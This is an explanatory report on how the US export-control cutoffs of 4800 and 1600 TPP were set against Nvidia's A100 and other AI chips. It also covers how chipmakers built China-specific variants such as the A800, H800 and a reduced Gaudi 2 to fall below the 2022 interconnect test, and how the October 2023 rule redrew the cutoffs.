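# How the 4800 and 1600 TPP export control cutoffs were set against existing AI chips

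## How a chip is scored: total processing performance and performance density

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries through export controls, which require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS first controlled AI chips in October 2022 and rewrote the technical criteria a year later. Since then, whether a chip needs a license has depended mostly on two scores. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic the chip can do in a second, and performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. The best-known cutoffs are 4800 TPP, and 1600 TPP combined with a minimum density.

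The most important chip to compare these numbers with is Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4992. This data-center processor went on sale in 2020, and AI companies in both the US and China were using it when BIS wrote its first rule.

### Licenses and the control list

An exporter that needs a license can ship only if BIS approves its application. BIS decides according to a review policy that it publishes for each kind of item and destination. Under a "presumption of denial" it rejects most applications, under a "presumption of approval" it grants most of them, and otherwise it decides case by case.

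So BIS may license a chip for one buyer and refuse it for another. Analysts at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the October 2023 rule to Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. They expected BIS to refuse a license to export an H100 to China, grant one for the Saudi subsidiary of a French cloud company, and decide case by case for a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent. The list of destinations has changed several times since. Most recently, in November 2026, BIS extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

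Exporters can ship some controlled chips to China without applying for a license, under License Exception NAC (the notification exception). The exporter notifies BIS of the planned shipment and may go ahead if BIS has not objected after 25 days.

BIS keeps its controlled goods in a long catalogue, the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips sit in ECCN 3A090. The type of chip hardly matters: the entry takes in graphics processors, tensor processing units, neural processors, programmable logic and custom chips alike. What counts is the score, and whether the company designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Paragraph .a of the entry holds the strictest cutoffs and paragraph .b a middle band. (A later paragraph, .c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, and has a separate measure that plays no part in the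 two scores.)

### Why count multiplications at all

A chip handles a neural network as a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the network mostly means multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the products. Training does this too, then works backward through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nearly all of this work consists of one operation, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers write it as D = A × B + C.

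The individual products do not have to be very exact, because small rounding errors tend to cancel out when thousands of terms are added together. A physicist simulating an explosion may want 64 bits for every number, while AI developers can use 16, and often 8. Shorter numbers need less wiring and circuitry, so a chip can process more of them at once. To a first approximation, a good training chip therefore does a huge number of low-precision multiply-accumulates in parallel, which is what BIS chose to measure.

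### Total processing performance

In the technical notes to its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined the score as follows:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**, aggregated over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because chipmakers' data sheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Twice the MacTOPS is therefore the speed listed on the data sheet in trillions of operations per second, as TFLOPS (for floating-point numbers) or TOPS (for integers). TPP is that speed multiplied by the number of bits.

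Multiplying by the bit length accounts for the fact that a chip's speed depends on the width of the numbers it processes. Designers usually make chips so that halving the width doubles the rate. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits will typically do 600 trillion at 8 bits with the same silicon. If BIS had set its cutoff in plain operations per second, it would have needed a different number for each width, or the 8-bit figure would have made every chip look twice as powerful. With the multiplication, both speeds give 4800 (300 × 16 and 600 × 8), and BIS uses this pair as its example of how a chip can reach the cutoff. TPP can be thought of as the rate at which bits of input go through the multipliers, which stays about constant whatever the width of the numbers.

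The doubling is a design convention that chips do not always follow, so a chip's TPP can differ between bit widths. The exporter calculates TPP for each width and the highest value counts, so a company cannot lower a chip's score by citing a format the chip handles badly. BIS assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its own literature, even though no real program reaches it, so an exaggerated claim can make a sale require a license.

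The notes replaced an older wording, "bits × TOPS", after companies complained that it could be calculated in several ways. CSET's analysts considered the two measures extremely similar, with the new one mostly adding detail that makes compliance easier. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats the definition unchanged in its text of ECCN 3A090. By late 2026, BIS was also using TPP to measure whole data centers. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule restricts data centers that provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s, to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

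### Dense and sparse figures

Data sheets often give two speeds for the same bit length. The higher one relies on sparsity, which means that many entries in the matrices (the grids of numbers that a network multiplies) are zero. A chip with suitable circuits can skip multiplications by zero, since they add nothing to the result. On Nvidia's A100, if developers set two out of every four weights to zero, the hardware skips them and the nominal speed doubles.

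The dense figure is the lower speed, without the shortcut. BIS uses only this figure for any chip that offers both. Marketing departments prefer the higher figure, and on some data sheets readers can find the dense speed only by following a footnote and halving the number in the table.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by BIS's "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The area includes only dies that compute (logic dies) and are made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon's surface in a fin or similar shape. According to CSET, this covers manufacturing processes of roughly 16 nanometers and below, which are used for practically every modern AI chip.

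The definition left some doubt about which memory counts toward a chip's area. Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, clarified at a briefing on November 6, 2023 that the whole area of the logic die counts, including its caches, which are small, fast memory stores. High-bandwidth memory, which sits in separate stacks next to the logic die inside the same package, does not count.

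BIS added performance density because buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by buying several small chips instead of one large one. Cutting a chip in half would halve its TPP but leave its density unchanged. Density also rises as designs and manufacturing improve, so CSET's analysts treat it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is.

### The A100 worked through

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 gives these dense speeds, among others:

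| Width of the numbers | Trillions of operations per second | Speed × bits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits (fastest mode) | 19.5 | 1248 |
| 32 bits (standard) | 19.5 | 624 |
| 16 bits | 312 | 4992 |
| 8 bits | 624 | 4992 |

The A100's highest value is 4992, which it reaches with both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The official formula uses multiply-accumulates. The A100 does 156 trillion of them a second at 16 bits, and 2 × 156 × 16 = 4992. The die measures 826 square millimeters, and all of that area counts because its transistors are non-planar. Dividing 4992 by 826 gives a performance density of 6.04.

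Neither total processing performance (TPP) nor performance density accounts for how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, how good its software is, or how fast it runs real programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the same TPP in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but also asked license applicants for memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity.

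### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

When people miscalculate TPP, they are usually off by a factor of two. For the A100, the wrong answer tends to be 9984 instead of 4992. One way to get it is to multiply the sparse 16-bit speed, 624 trillion operations per second, by 16. Another is to multiply the dense 8-bit speed, also 624 trillion, by 16 instead of 8. A third is to multiply the correct dense 16-bit speed, 312 trillion, by 32 because the A100 keeps its running totals in 32 bits. But the formula uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied (the longer of the two, if they differ), not that of the total.

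Halving a speed that is already dense gives a TPP half as high as it should be. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* makes this mistake with the H100. It treats the chip's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second as a sparse figure and halves it, which gives a TPP of 7912. But 989 trillion is the dense speed, and Nvidia's sparse figure is 1979 trillion, so the correct TPP is about 15,800. Both scores are well over the 4800 cutoff, so the mistake doesn't affect the article's conclusion, but it would make a chip only slightly over the cutoff appear to fall below it.

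Scoring a chip at a poorly chosen precision can also make it appear to fall below the cutoffs. Using the A100's 64-bit speed, as would be natural for a scientific supercomputer, gives a score of 1248, which would wrongly place the chip below even the 1600 cutoff.

The hard part of calculating performance density is usually deciding what area to count. If the memory stacks around an A100 covered 500 square millimeters and someone included them, the density would drop from 6.04 to about 3.8, with no change to the chip. Leaving out the caches would raise the density. Manufacturers also routinely disable part of a die to get around defects, and the A100 runs with 108 of the 128 processing blocks that Nvidia put on it. The disabled blocks add nothing to the finished chip's TPP but still take up area, so they lower its density. A bare die can also have a higher TPP than the packaged chip made from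 it, according to CSET.

A product with more than one die is scored as a whole package. Suppose a package has two identical dies, each with a TPP of 3000 and an area of 500 square millimeters. Each die is under the 4800 cutoff, but the package scores 6000 and exceeds it. Its performance density is 6000 divided by 1000, or 6, the same as for each die alone. According to CSET's analysts, separately packaged chips on one circuit board also count together, because the regulations define an integrated circuit so broadly.

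### Who does the scoring

The exporter ordinarily calculates a chip's TPP and performance density from the manufacturer's data sheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) specifies that exporters who want to use the notification exception must send the bureau (BIS) both figures and a data sheet or similar document. For chips covered by its January 2026 policy, BIS also required an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the specifications before export.

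Scores are hard to check at a foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs. CSET's analysts pointed out that foundries have no technology for reading TPP or density off a design file, so they mostly had to believe what their customers told them. Since January 2025, BIS has required a foundry to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a data-center chip under 3A090.a. An approved or authorized designer can overcome the presumption by vouching for the scores. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors, if the packaging takes place somewhere BIS accepts. (The A100 has about 54 billion.) Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for designers it has neither approved nor authorized.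 A transistor count is a much cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can estimate it without asking the customer, by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its own process fits into a square millimeter.

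## 2022 to mid-2023: the A100 sets the 4800 cutoff, and chips are built around it

On August 26, 2022, six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published any rule on AI chips, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for all further sales of the A100 to China. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered Hong Kong and Russia, systems containing the A100, and the H100, which Nvidia had announced but not yet shipped. Nvidia told its investors five days later in a securities filing. *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (Mejia, 2022) reproduces the filing.

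According to the filing, Nvidia would also need a license for any future chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip input and output both reached "thresholds that are roughly equivalent to the A100". This is Nvidia's summary of what the government told it, and it contains no numbers. It is still probably the most direct public evidence of where the 4800 cutoff came from, because it identifies the reference chip and the two quantities that BIS used in October.

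BIS made the demand in an "is informed" letter. BIS can use such a letter to impose a license requirement on a company when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use, but it rarely sends one (Lowenstein Sandler, 2022). AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, also received one. AMD expected to lose sales of its MI250 but not of the older MI100 (Fortune, 2022). This is consistent with a cutoff set at the A100, which has a TPP of 4992. Based on AMD's published 16-bit speeds, the MI250 has a TPP of about 5790 and the MI100 about 2950.

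Nvidia estimated that it could lose up to $400 million in sales that quarter, out of a forecast $5.9 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Its share price fell 6 percent, and the company warned that the H100 might be delayed (Chen, *The AI Lockout*, 2023). The government removed much of that risk within a day. It authorized the exports Nvidia needed to continue developing the H100, support for American users of the A100 until March 2023, and order handling through Nvidia's Hong Kong facility until September 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports*, 2022). BIS wanted to stop Chinese customers from buying the chips and was willing to leave Nvidia's supply chain alone.

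### The two-part test of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) replaced the private letters with a public rule, which created ECCN 3A090. A chip fell under the new entry only if it met both of these conditions:

- a compute score of 4800 or more, calculated as bit length × trillions of operations per second ("bits × TOPS", the forerunner of TPP and in practice almost the same number);
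- interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs except those to its volatile memory.

Exporters needed a license to send such a chip to any buyer in China, military or civilian, and BIS would presume denial for nearly all applications. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the end of a long attempt to keep American chips from China's military while selling them to everyone else there. Since China had a policy of merging its civilian and military technology, the Biden administration concluded that only a ban on sales to all buyers would work.

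The two cutoffs sit almost exactly on the A100:

| | Cutoff | A100 | A100's margin over the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute score | 4800 | 4992 | 4% |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s | none |

The 600 in the A100 column is the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between processors. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 gigabytes per second each. It also has a standard PCIe connection to the rest of the server, which adds 64, so a strict count of all inputs and outputs is 664. The chip meets the condition on either count.

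BIS gave no reason for choosing 4800. But the speeds in its worked example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8, are just below the A100's 312 and 624. It looks very much as if someone rounded down the A100's speeds. This is an inference from arithmetic, since BIS did not present the example as the origin of the cutoff. The inference is strong because the A100 also matches on interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia had described the earlier limits in terms of the same chip.

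Rounding down also made the compute test harder to avoid. If the cutoff had been exactly 4992, Nvidia could have fallen below it by running the A100 a fraction of a percent slower. With the cutoff at 4800, Nvidia would have had to slow the chip by nearly 4 percent. That is still a small margin, and the interconnect test left even less.

The A100's figure of 4992 depends on reading the 2022 notes in the ordinary way. BIS then defined the bit length of an operation as the longest of any input *or output*, so an exporter who took the definition literally could have counted the A100's 32-bit running totals and arrived at 9984.

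### Why a chip had to meet both conditions

Developers split the training of a large model across hundreds or thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. A chip that calculates fast but communicates slowly sits idle part of the time. Gaming cards mostly work alone, and Nvidia gives most of them no fast link to other cards. A rule that covers only chips with both high speed and high interconnect bandwidth therefore restricts chips built for large clusters but not gaming cards.

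A test based on compute alone would also have covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale the same month and has a compute score of about 5285, higher than the A100's. In spring 2023, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security described the existing approach to The Economist as a search for a "sweet spot" between computing power and interconnect bandwidth. Controlling computing power alone would be simpler, in his view, but it would mean extending the restrictions to less powerful chips, and possibly to a gaming market then worth $40 billion a year.

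A chip industry executive who knew about the private talks with regulators told Reuters that officials had to draw the line somewhere, and that wherever they drew it, they would have to avoid immediate disruption while still degrading China's capability over time (Taipei Times, 2023). Part of the strategy was to avoid a shock so great that Chinese companies would abandon American chips altogether.

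The "over time" part depended on the cutoffs staying fixed while technology advanced. *US restricts GPU sales to China*, an October 2022 forum post quoting press coverage of the rule, includes an account of a briefing by senior officials. They said the measures would reach only the most advanced chips, but conceded that the limits could become more restrictive as technology outpaced them. But the rule capped compute and interconnect bandwidth only in combination, so a company could make its chips for China as fast as it liked if it kept interconnect bandwidth below 600 gigabytes per second. A cap on compute alone would have become more restrictive in the way the officials described.

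The table below applies the test to some well-known chips, using the manufacturers' dense speeds. The interconnect column leaves out PCIe, but including it would not change any of the results.

| Chip | Compute score | Interconnect (GB/s) | License needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2000 | 300 | No |
| AMD MI100 | 2950 | 276 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5285 | none | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 4992 | 600 | Yes |
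| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 | 4992 | 400 | No |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No |

The V100 and the MI100 were older products that BIS evidently meant to spare, and the RTX 4090 was a gaming card. But Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, and each has the same compute score as the controlled chip it replaced.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia said that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022 and met the government's "clear test" for reduced export control, in a statement quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*. Production therefore began before the October rule or within weeks of it. Nvidia already knew from the August letter which two quantities counted and roughly where the limits lay, so it did not need to wait for the published numbers.

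Nvidia changed little in making the A800, according to the specifications in Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a server maker's product guide. The A800 has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as the A100, and therefore the same TPP score. Like the 80-gigabyte A100, it has 80 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second. Only the NVLink bandwidth differs, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which corresponds to eight working connections out of twelve.

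Nvidia told investors in its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* that sales of alternative products into China had largely offset the loss from the restrictions in the three months to the end of October 2022. It did not name the products. Nvidia had feared losing up to $400 million that quarter, but its data-center revenue rose slightly. China had at times accounted for as much as a quarter of that revenue, according to Fortune (2024).

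The H800 followed in March 2023 and took the same approach. Lenovo Press's H100 guide listed the H100 as unavailable in China, Hong Kong and Macau and directed customers there to the H800. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its models on H800s, and its paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut NVLink bandwidth from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400 to comply with the regulations. The cut was 56 percent, compared with 33 percent for the A800, because the H100 started much further above the limit.

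The H800's compute stayed far above the 4800 cutoff. Lenovo Press lists the plug-in card version at 1,513 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, so the dense speed is about 756 trillion and the TPP is about 12,100. The faster version, which Nvidia mounts directly on a server board, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the A100's.

Nvidia also removed almost all of the H800's ability to do 64-bit arithmetic. The plug-in card can do 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while the corresponding H100 can do up to 51 trillion. ECCN 3A090 did not require this cut, since both chips get their highest scores from shorter numbers. The more likely reason is a separate part of the October 2022 rule, which restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers and defined a supercomputer partly by its 64-bit speed. The Reuters report in the Taipei Times describes a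 limit on "extremely precise numbers" as one half of the chip restrictions, which seems to mix up the two controls. Its industry sources thought that limit was effective against military supercomputing, but it hardly affected AI, which uses shorter numbers.

Nvidia defended the products by saying they would fall further behind those sold elsewhere. The October controls, it told Reuters, "require that we create products with an expanding gap between the two markets". Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, added that the gap would grow quickly as training requirements doubled every six to twelve months. This was true only of interconnect bandwidth, which had to stay below 600 gigabytes per second on chips for Chinese buyers however fast chips became elsewhere. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described a hypothetical future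 chip with ten times the H100's compute, five times its memory bandwidth and an interconnect of 500 gigabytes per second. That chip would have a TPP of around 158,000, or 33 times the cutoff, but a company could have shipped it to China without a license.

Patel and colleagues also doubted that the cut was permanent. BIS had covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden bandwidth, and Nvidia said buyers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. But Nvidia had earlier sold gaming cards with a limiter to discourage cryptocurrency miners, and users had found ways to undo it. Patel and colleagues argued that somebody might restore the A800's extra connections unless Nvidia had physically disabled them, and that no inspector could check for this after the sale. They offered no evidence that anyone had restored the connections.

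### Intel's Gaudi 2 for China

Intel made the same kind of change to the Gaudi 2, an AI chip for data centers. The standard version has a TPP of about 6900, well over the 4800 cutoff. Instead of NVLink, it uses 24 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second each, which together carry 600 gigabytes per second counting both directions, exactly the limit. The version Intel introduced in Beijing in July 2023 has 21 ports, which carry 525 gigabytes per second. The PCIe connection adds 64, for a total of 589.

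Intel therefore removed an eighth of the ports from the Chinese version of Gaudi 2 without reducing its compute. It had little time to sell the chip, because BIS rewrote the rule three months later. Fortune (2023) described the change as closing a loophole that had let companies like Nvidia and Intel sell less powerful AI chips to China. Sales figures for the Chinese Gaudi 2 do not seem to be public, and accounts of the period mostly cover Nvidia's products.

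### How much training speed the cut cost

The best-known estimate is in the Taipei Times report, where industry experts told Reuters in May 2023 that the H800 would take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest American chips on some AI tasks. Naveen Rao, then head of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train models on limited hardware, gave the same range for the slowdown of a whole system. These were expert guesses, made when Nvidia had not published the H800's specifications and was not yet shipping it in large numbers.

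A little arithmetic shows that the range is plausible. Suppose that an H100 spends a share *c* of its training time waiting for data over NVLink. Cutting the bandwidth from 900 to 400 makes that part take 2.25 times as long and leaves the rest unchanged:

**new training time = (1 − c) + 2.25c = 1 + 1.25c**

A 10 percent slowdown then means that the H100 spent 8 percent of its time waiting, and a 30 percent slowdown means 24 percent. The A800's bandwidth fell from 600 to 400, so its formula is 1 + 0.5*c*, and the same shares of waiting slow it by only 4 to 12 percent. If programmers have the chips calculate while data is in transit, *c* shrinks and the loss can come close to zero.

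Some people in the same report spoke of costs doubling, and one unnamed source compared a $20 million training run in China to a $10 million run elsewhere. In the formula, doubling would require the H100 to spend 80 percent of its time waiting. That would mean a very badly organized training run, so doubling is better understood as a worst case. The source's point was that Alibaba or Baidu could afford the higher cost.

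How long chips wait depends on how developers divide the model. With tensor parallelism, they split each layer's matrices between several chips, which must combine their partial results within every layer. This produces heavy traffic, so developers usually keep it inside a single server, where NVLink connects eight chips and is much faster than the separate network between servers. With pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a consecutive block of layers and passes on only the output of its last layer, which is far less data.

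Patel and colleagues used this to argue that the cut was nearly harmless. They judged 400 gigabytes per second enough for most ways of dividing the work, including tensor parallelism over eight chips. They also noted that the largest H100 clusters gave each chip only 50 gigabytes per second to the network outside its server. The H800's limit did not affect these links, which were already the slowest in the system.

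DeepSeek's engineers, who had used the chips, partly disagree. They write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that they avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink. To compensate, they gave each server of eight H800s eight fast network adapters. They also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that shrinks *c* by overlapping communication with computation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says they trained the model on 2,048 H800s with 16-way pipeline parallelism and reduced its memory use enough to train without tensor parallelism.

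So the limit did burden DeepSeek, but much of the burden was extra engineering work rather than longer training time. Rao had told Reuters in 2023 that there were ways around the limit "algorithmically" and that it would not be a real barrier for perhaps ten years. DeepSeek published its results long after BIS had abandoned the interconnect test, and they include no comparison with an identical run on H100s, so it is unclear from them whether the true loss was nearer 10 percent or 30 percent. But they show that a capable team could train a very strong model on chips that Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 test.

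Chinese buyers were also comparing the H800 with what they already had. Tencent estimated that systems with the new chip would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. The control was meant to degrade China's capability over time, but six months in, it still allowed sales of a chip that Tencent expected to make training almost three times as fast.

### How many chips Nvidia shipped

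There is no official count of A800 and H800 sales to China. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) puts them at hundreds of thousands of units by October 2023. A month earlier, SemiAnalysis had forecast that China would have more than a million Nvidia chips of at least A100 quality by the end of 2024, but that forecast assumed that sales would continue, and they did not.

Fortune, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in November 2023 that the new rules could force Nvidia to cancel $5 billion of orders from China. Nvidia had already delivered the chips due that year and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders early. Although these were orders rather than deliveries, their value was more than ten times the quarterly loss Nvidia had warned of when the first letter arrived.

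### BIS drops the interconnect test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its change of mind in the preamble to the October 2023 rule. It wrote that it had continued to study the controls after issuing them, using press and other open reporting, public comments and intelligence, and had learned that some chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS did not name the chips or publish a measurement, but the A800 and H800 are the obvious candidates, and a loss of 10 to 30 percent would fit the phrase.

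One possible response was to lower the interconnect cutoff, for example from 600 to 300 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could have answered by disabling a few more connections, and judging by DeepSeek's later experience, developers would have adapted again. Another was to control computing power alone, as Drexel had described, and accept the trouble with gaming cards. In September 2023 Patel and colleagues listed a similar measure among many possible restrictions, a limit on chips above 1,000 trillion operations per second. They did not specify a bit length, but at 8 bits the limit would correspond to a compute score of 8000, which would have blocked the H800 but allowed the A800.

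BIS worked on the new criteria with its technical advisory committees, groups of outside experts, mostly from industry. It had also consulted them before the first rule, but hurriedly, saying that national security required quick action. BIS kept the 4800 cutoff and removed the interconnect condition, so a data-center chip with a score of 4800 or more now needed a license no matter how slowly it exchanged data with other chips. BIS also added density limits to catch smaller chips. To address the gaming problem, it partially exempted chips not intended for data centers.

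The 4800 cutoff, which BIS had chosen as one of two criteria describing the A100, thus became a limit on its own. In a filing, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800, its chips for China, alongside the A100 and H100 among the products that would need licenses. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, 2023. But Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its data-center chips with a TPP of 4800 or more. This ended the early deliveries. The change surprised few people in the industry. Patel and colleagues wrote that rumors of a ban on the A800 and H800 had circulated for a long time, and that their forecasts had assumed one in the last quarter of the year.

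They also listed Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X as chips that removing the interconnect test would block. This is right for the Chinese version of the Gaudi 2. But the standard Gaudi 2 already met both of the 2022 conditions, and AMD had expected since the first letters to lose Chinese sales of the closely related MI250, so the list is more reliable for which chips the 2023 rule covered than for which ones it added.

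One statement in the preamble contradicts all of this. A company had asked BIS how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the official name for the interconnect measure, and BIS answered under Topic 21 that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". The revised entry has no such parameter. Its cutoffs use only total processing performance and performance density, and it could not have covered the A800 and H800 if it had kept the 600-gigabyte condition. BIS may have written the answer for an earlier draft and failed to update it, but it gave no explanation. The answer had no legal effect because exporters have to follow the entry, not the preamble, but anyone who reads only the responses to comments will think the interconnect test is still in force.

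## October 2023: the new cutoffs and the chips on each side of them

Without the interconnect test, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed another way to identify the chips it worried about. The rule it released on October 17, 2023 uses a chip's total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and whether the company designed or marketed it for data centers. BIS explained why it added a density measure, but not how it chose the cutoff values.

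### The text of the cutoffs

In the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published, ECCN 3A090 has two paragraphs with two conditions each. A chip falls under paragraph .a, the strict one, if it has either:

- a TPP of 4800 or more (3A090.a.1), or
- a TPP of 1600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more (3A090.a.2).

It falls under paragraph .b, the middle band, if it has either:

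- a TPP of at least 2400 but below 4800, with a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92 (3A090.b.1), or
- a TPP of at least 1600, with a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92 (3A090.b.2).

"Or more" means that a chip scoring exactly 4800 needs a license. The four conditions are easier to follow as a grid, which applies to data-center chips:

| | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
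|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TPP below 1600** | free | free | free | free |
| **1600 to below 2400** | free | free | .b | .a |
| **2400 to below 4800** | free | .b | .b | .a |
| **4800 or more** | .a | .a | .a | .a |

In the top row every chip gets the same treatment, and in the bottom row density makes no difference. In the rows between, die area can decide the result. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2000 falls under .a if its die measures 337 square millimeters or less, because its density is then above 5.92. With a larger die of up to 625 square millimeters it falls under .b, and above that size it falls under neither. So of two chips with the same speed, the one with the bigger die can get the lighter treatment. Density is a stand-in for how advanced a chip is. A company that needs twice the silicon for the same speed is usually using an older process or design, and its chip will usually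 draw more power for the same work.

Almost no chips fall in the cell for 2400 to 4800 TPP at a density below 1.6. A chip with a TPP of 2400 would need 1500 square millimeters of silicon to bring its density down to 1.6, and the machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimeters at a time. Any single-die data-center chip with modern transistors therefore falls under 3A090 once it reaches 2400 TPP, and only a package with several dies could stay out.

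Paragraphs .a.1 and .b.2 also overlap, because BIS put no upper limit on TPP in .b.2. A chip with a TPP of 6000 and a density of 4, roughly the figures for AMD's MI250X, meets both. BIS allowed exporters to ship .b chips under a lighter procedure, but it excluded any data-center chip "meeting the parameters of 3A090.a", so the stricter paragraph applies to data-center chips that meet both.

### What each class meant for a sale to China

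For a data-center chip under .a, the exporter needed a license, and BIS would presume denial.

An exporter could use the notification exception to ship a data-center chip under .b unless BIS objected within 25 days. BIS described the .b chips as less powerful ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. Analysts at CSET called the procedure an expedited license and noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would apply. Exporters therefore could not tell from the rule whether .b was a mild restriction or a near-ban, because that depended on how BIS used its power to object.

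A chip outside both paragraphs needed no license under 3A090. It would normally still fall under 3A991.p, which has a much lower threshold of 8 trillion operations per second. That entry carries only anti-terrorism controls, which do not by themselves restrict ordinary sales to China. Other parts of the regulations could still block a sale, for example if the buyer was on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted organizations.

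These classes also applied to whole machines. Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that any system containing a covered chip, including its DGX and HGX servers, needed a license.

BIS also extended the controls to more countries. The 2022 rule had covered China and Macau, and by CSET's count the new one added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. According to Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), the government had already told the company privately in July 2023 that some A100 and H100 products needed licenses for certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. The cutoffs were the same everywhere, but they had their full effect only in China and the other arms-embargoed destinations. For most of the added countries, BIS would presume approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau,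 China or another arms-embargoed country. Exporters of .b chips to those countries did not have to notify BIS.

### Data-center chips and all the others

For chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, Note 2 to 3A090 replaces the grid with a single cutoff of 4800 TPP, regardless of density. A chip at or above that cutoff formally falls under paragraph .a, but the exporter may still use the notification exception.

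If BIS rejects an exporter's notification for a non-data-center chip, the exporter has to apply for a regular license or give up the sale. CSET's summary that these chips never require a regular license is therefore slightly too strong.

BIS did not define "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" in the entry. CSET expected officials and lawyers to look at the hardware, where a socket for a high-bandwidth connection suggests a data-center product, and at what the company tells the public in data sheets and press releases. Either kind of evidence is enough because the wording is "designed *or* marketed", so a chip designed for gaming still counts as a data-center product if the company markets it for servers.

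The test concerns the seller's intentions, so a gaming card stays in the same class even if a buyer in Shenzhen puts it in a server rack. Separate rules on end uses might still apply, for instance if the exporter knows that the cards are going into a supercomputer. According to CSET, BIS drew the distinction to avoid controlling advanced chips that are hard to use in data centers for training large models. Gaming cards with little memory and no fast link to other cards fit that description fairly well, though "hard to use" is a matter of degree.

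Nvidia's products show how much a chip's classification depends on its label. The L4, a small data-center card sold for video processing and running trained AI models, has a TPP of about 1940 and a density of about 6.6. That puts it in .a, the same class as the H100. Nvidia builds the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, around the same die design, AD104, but runs it at a higher clock speed with slightly more of the die switched on. The gaming card has a TPP of about 2570, yet it needs no license for China.

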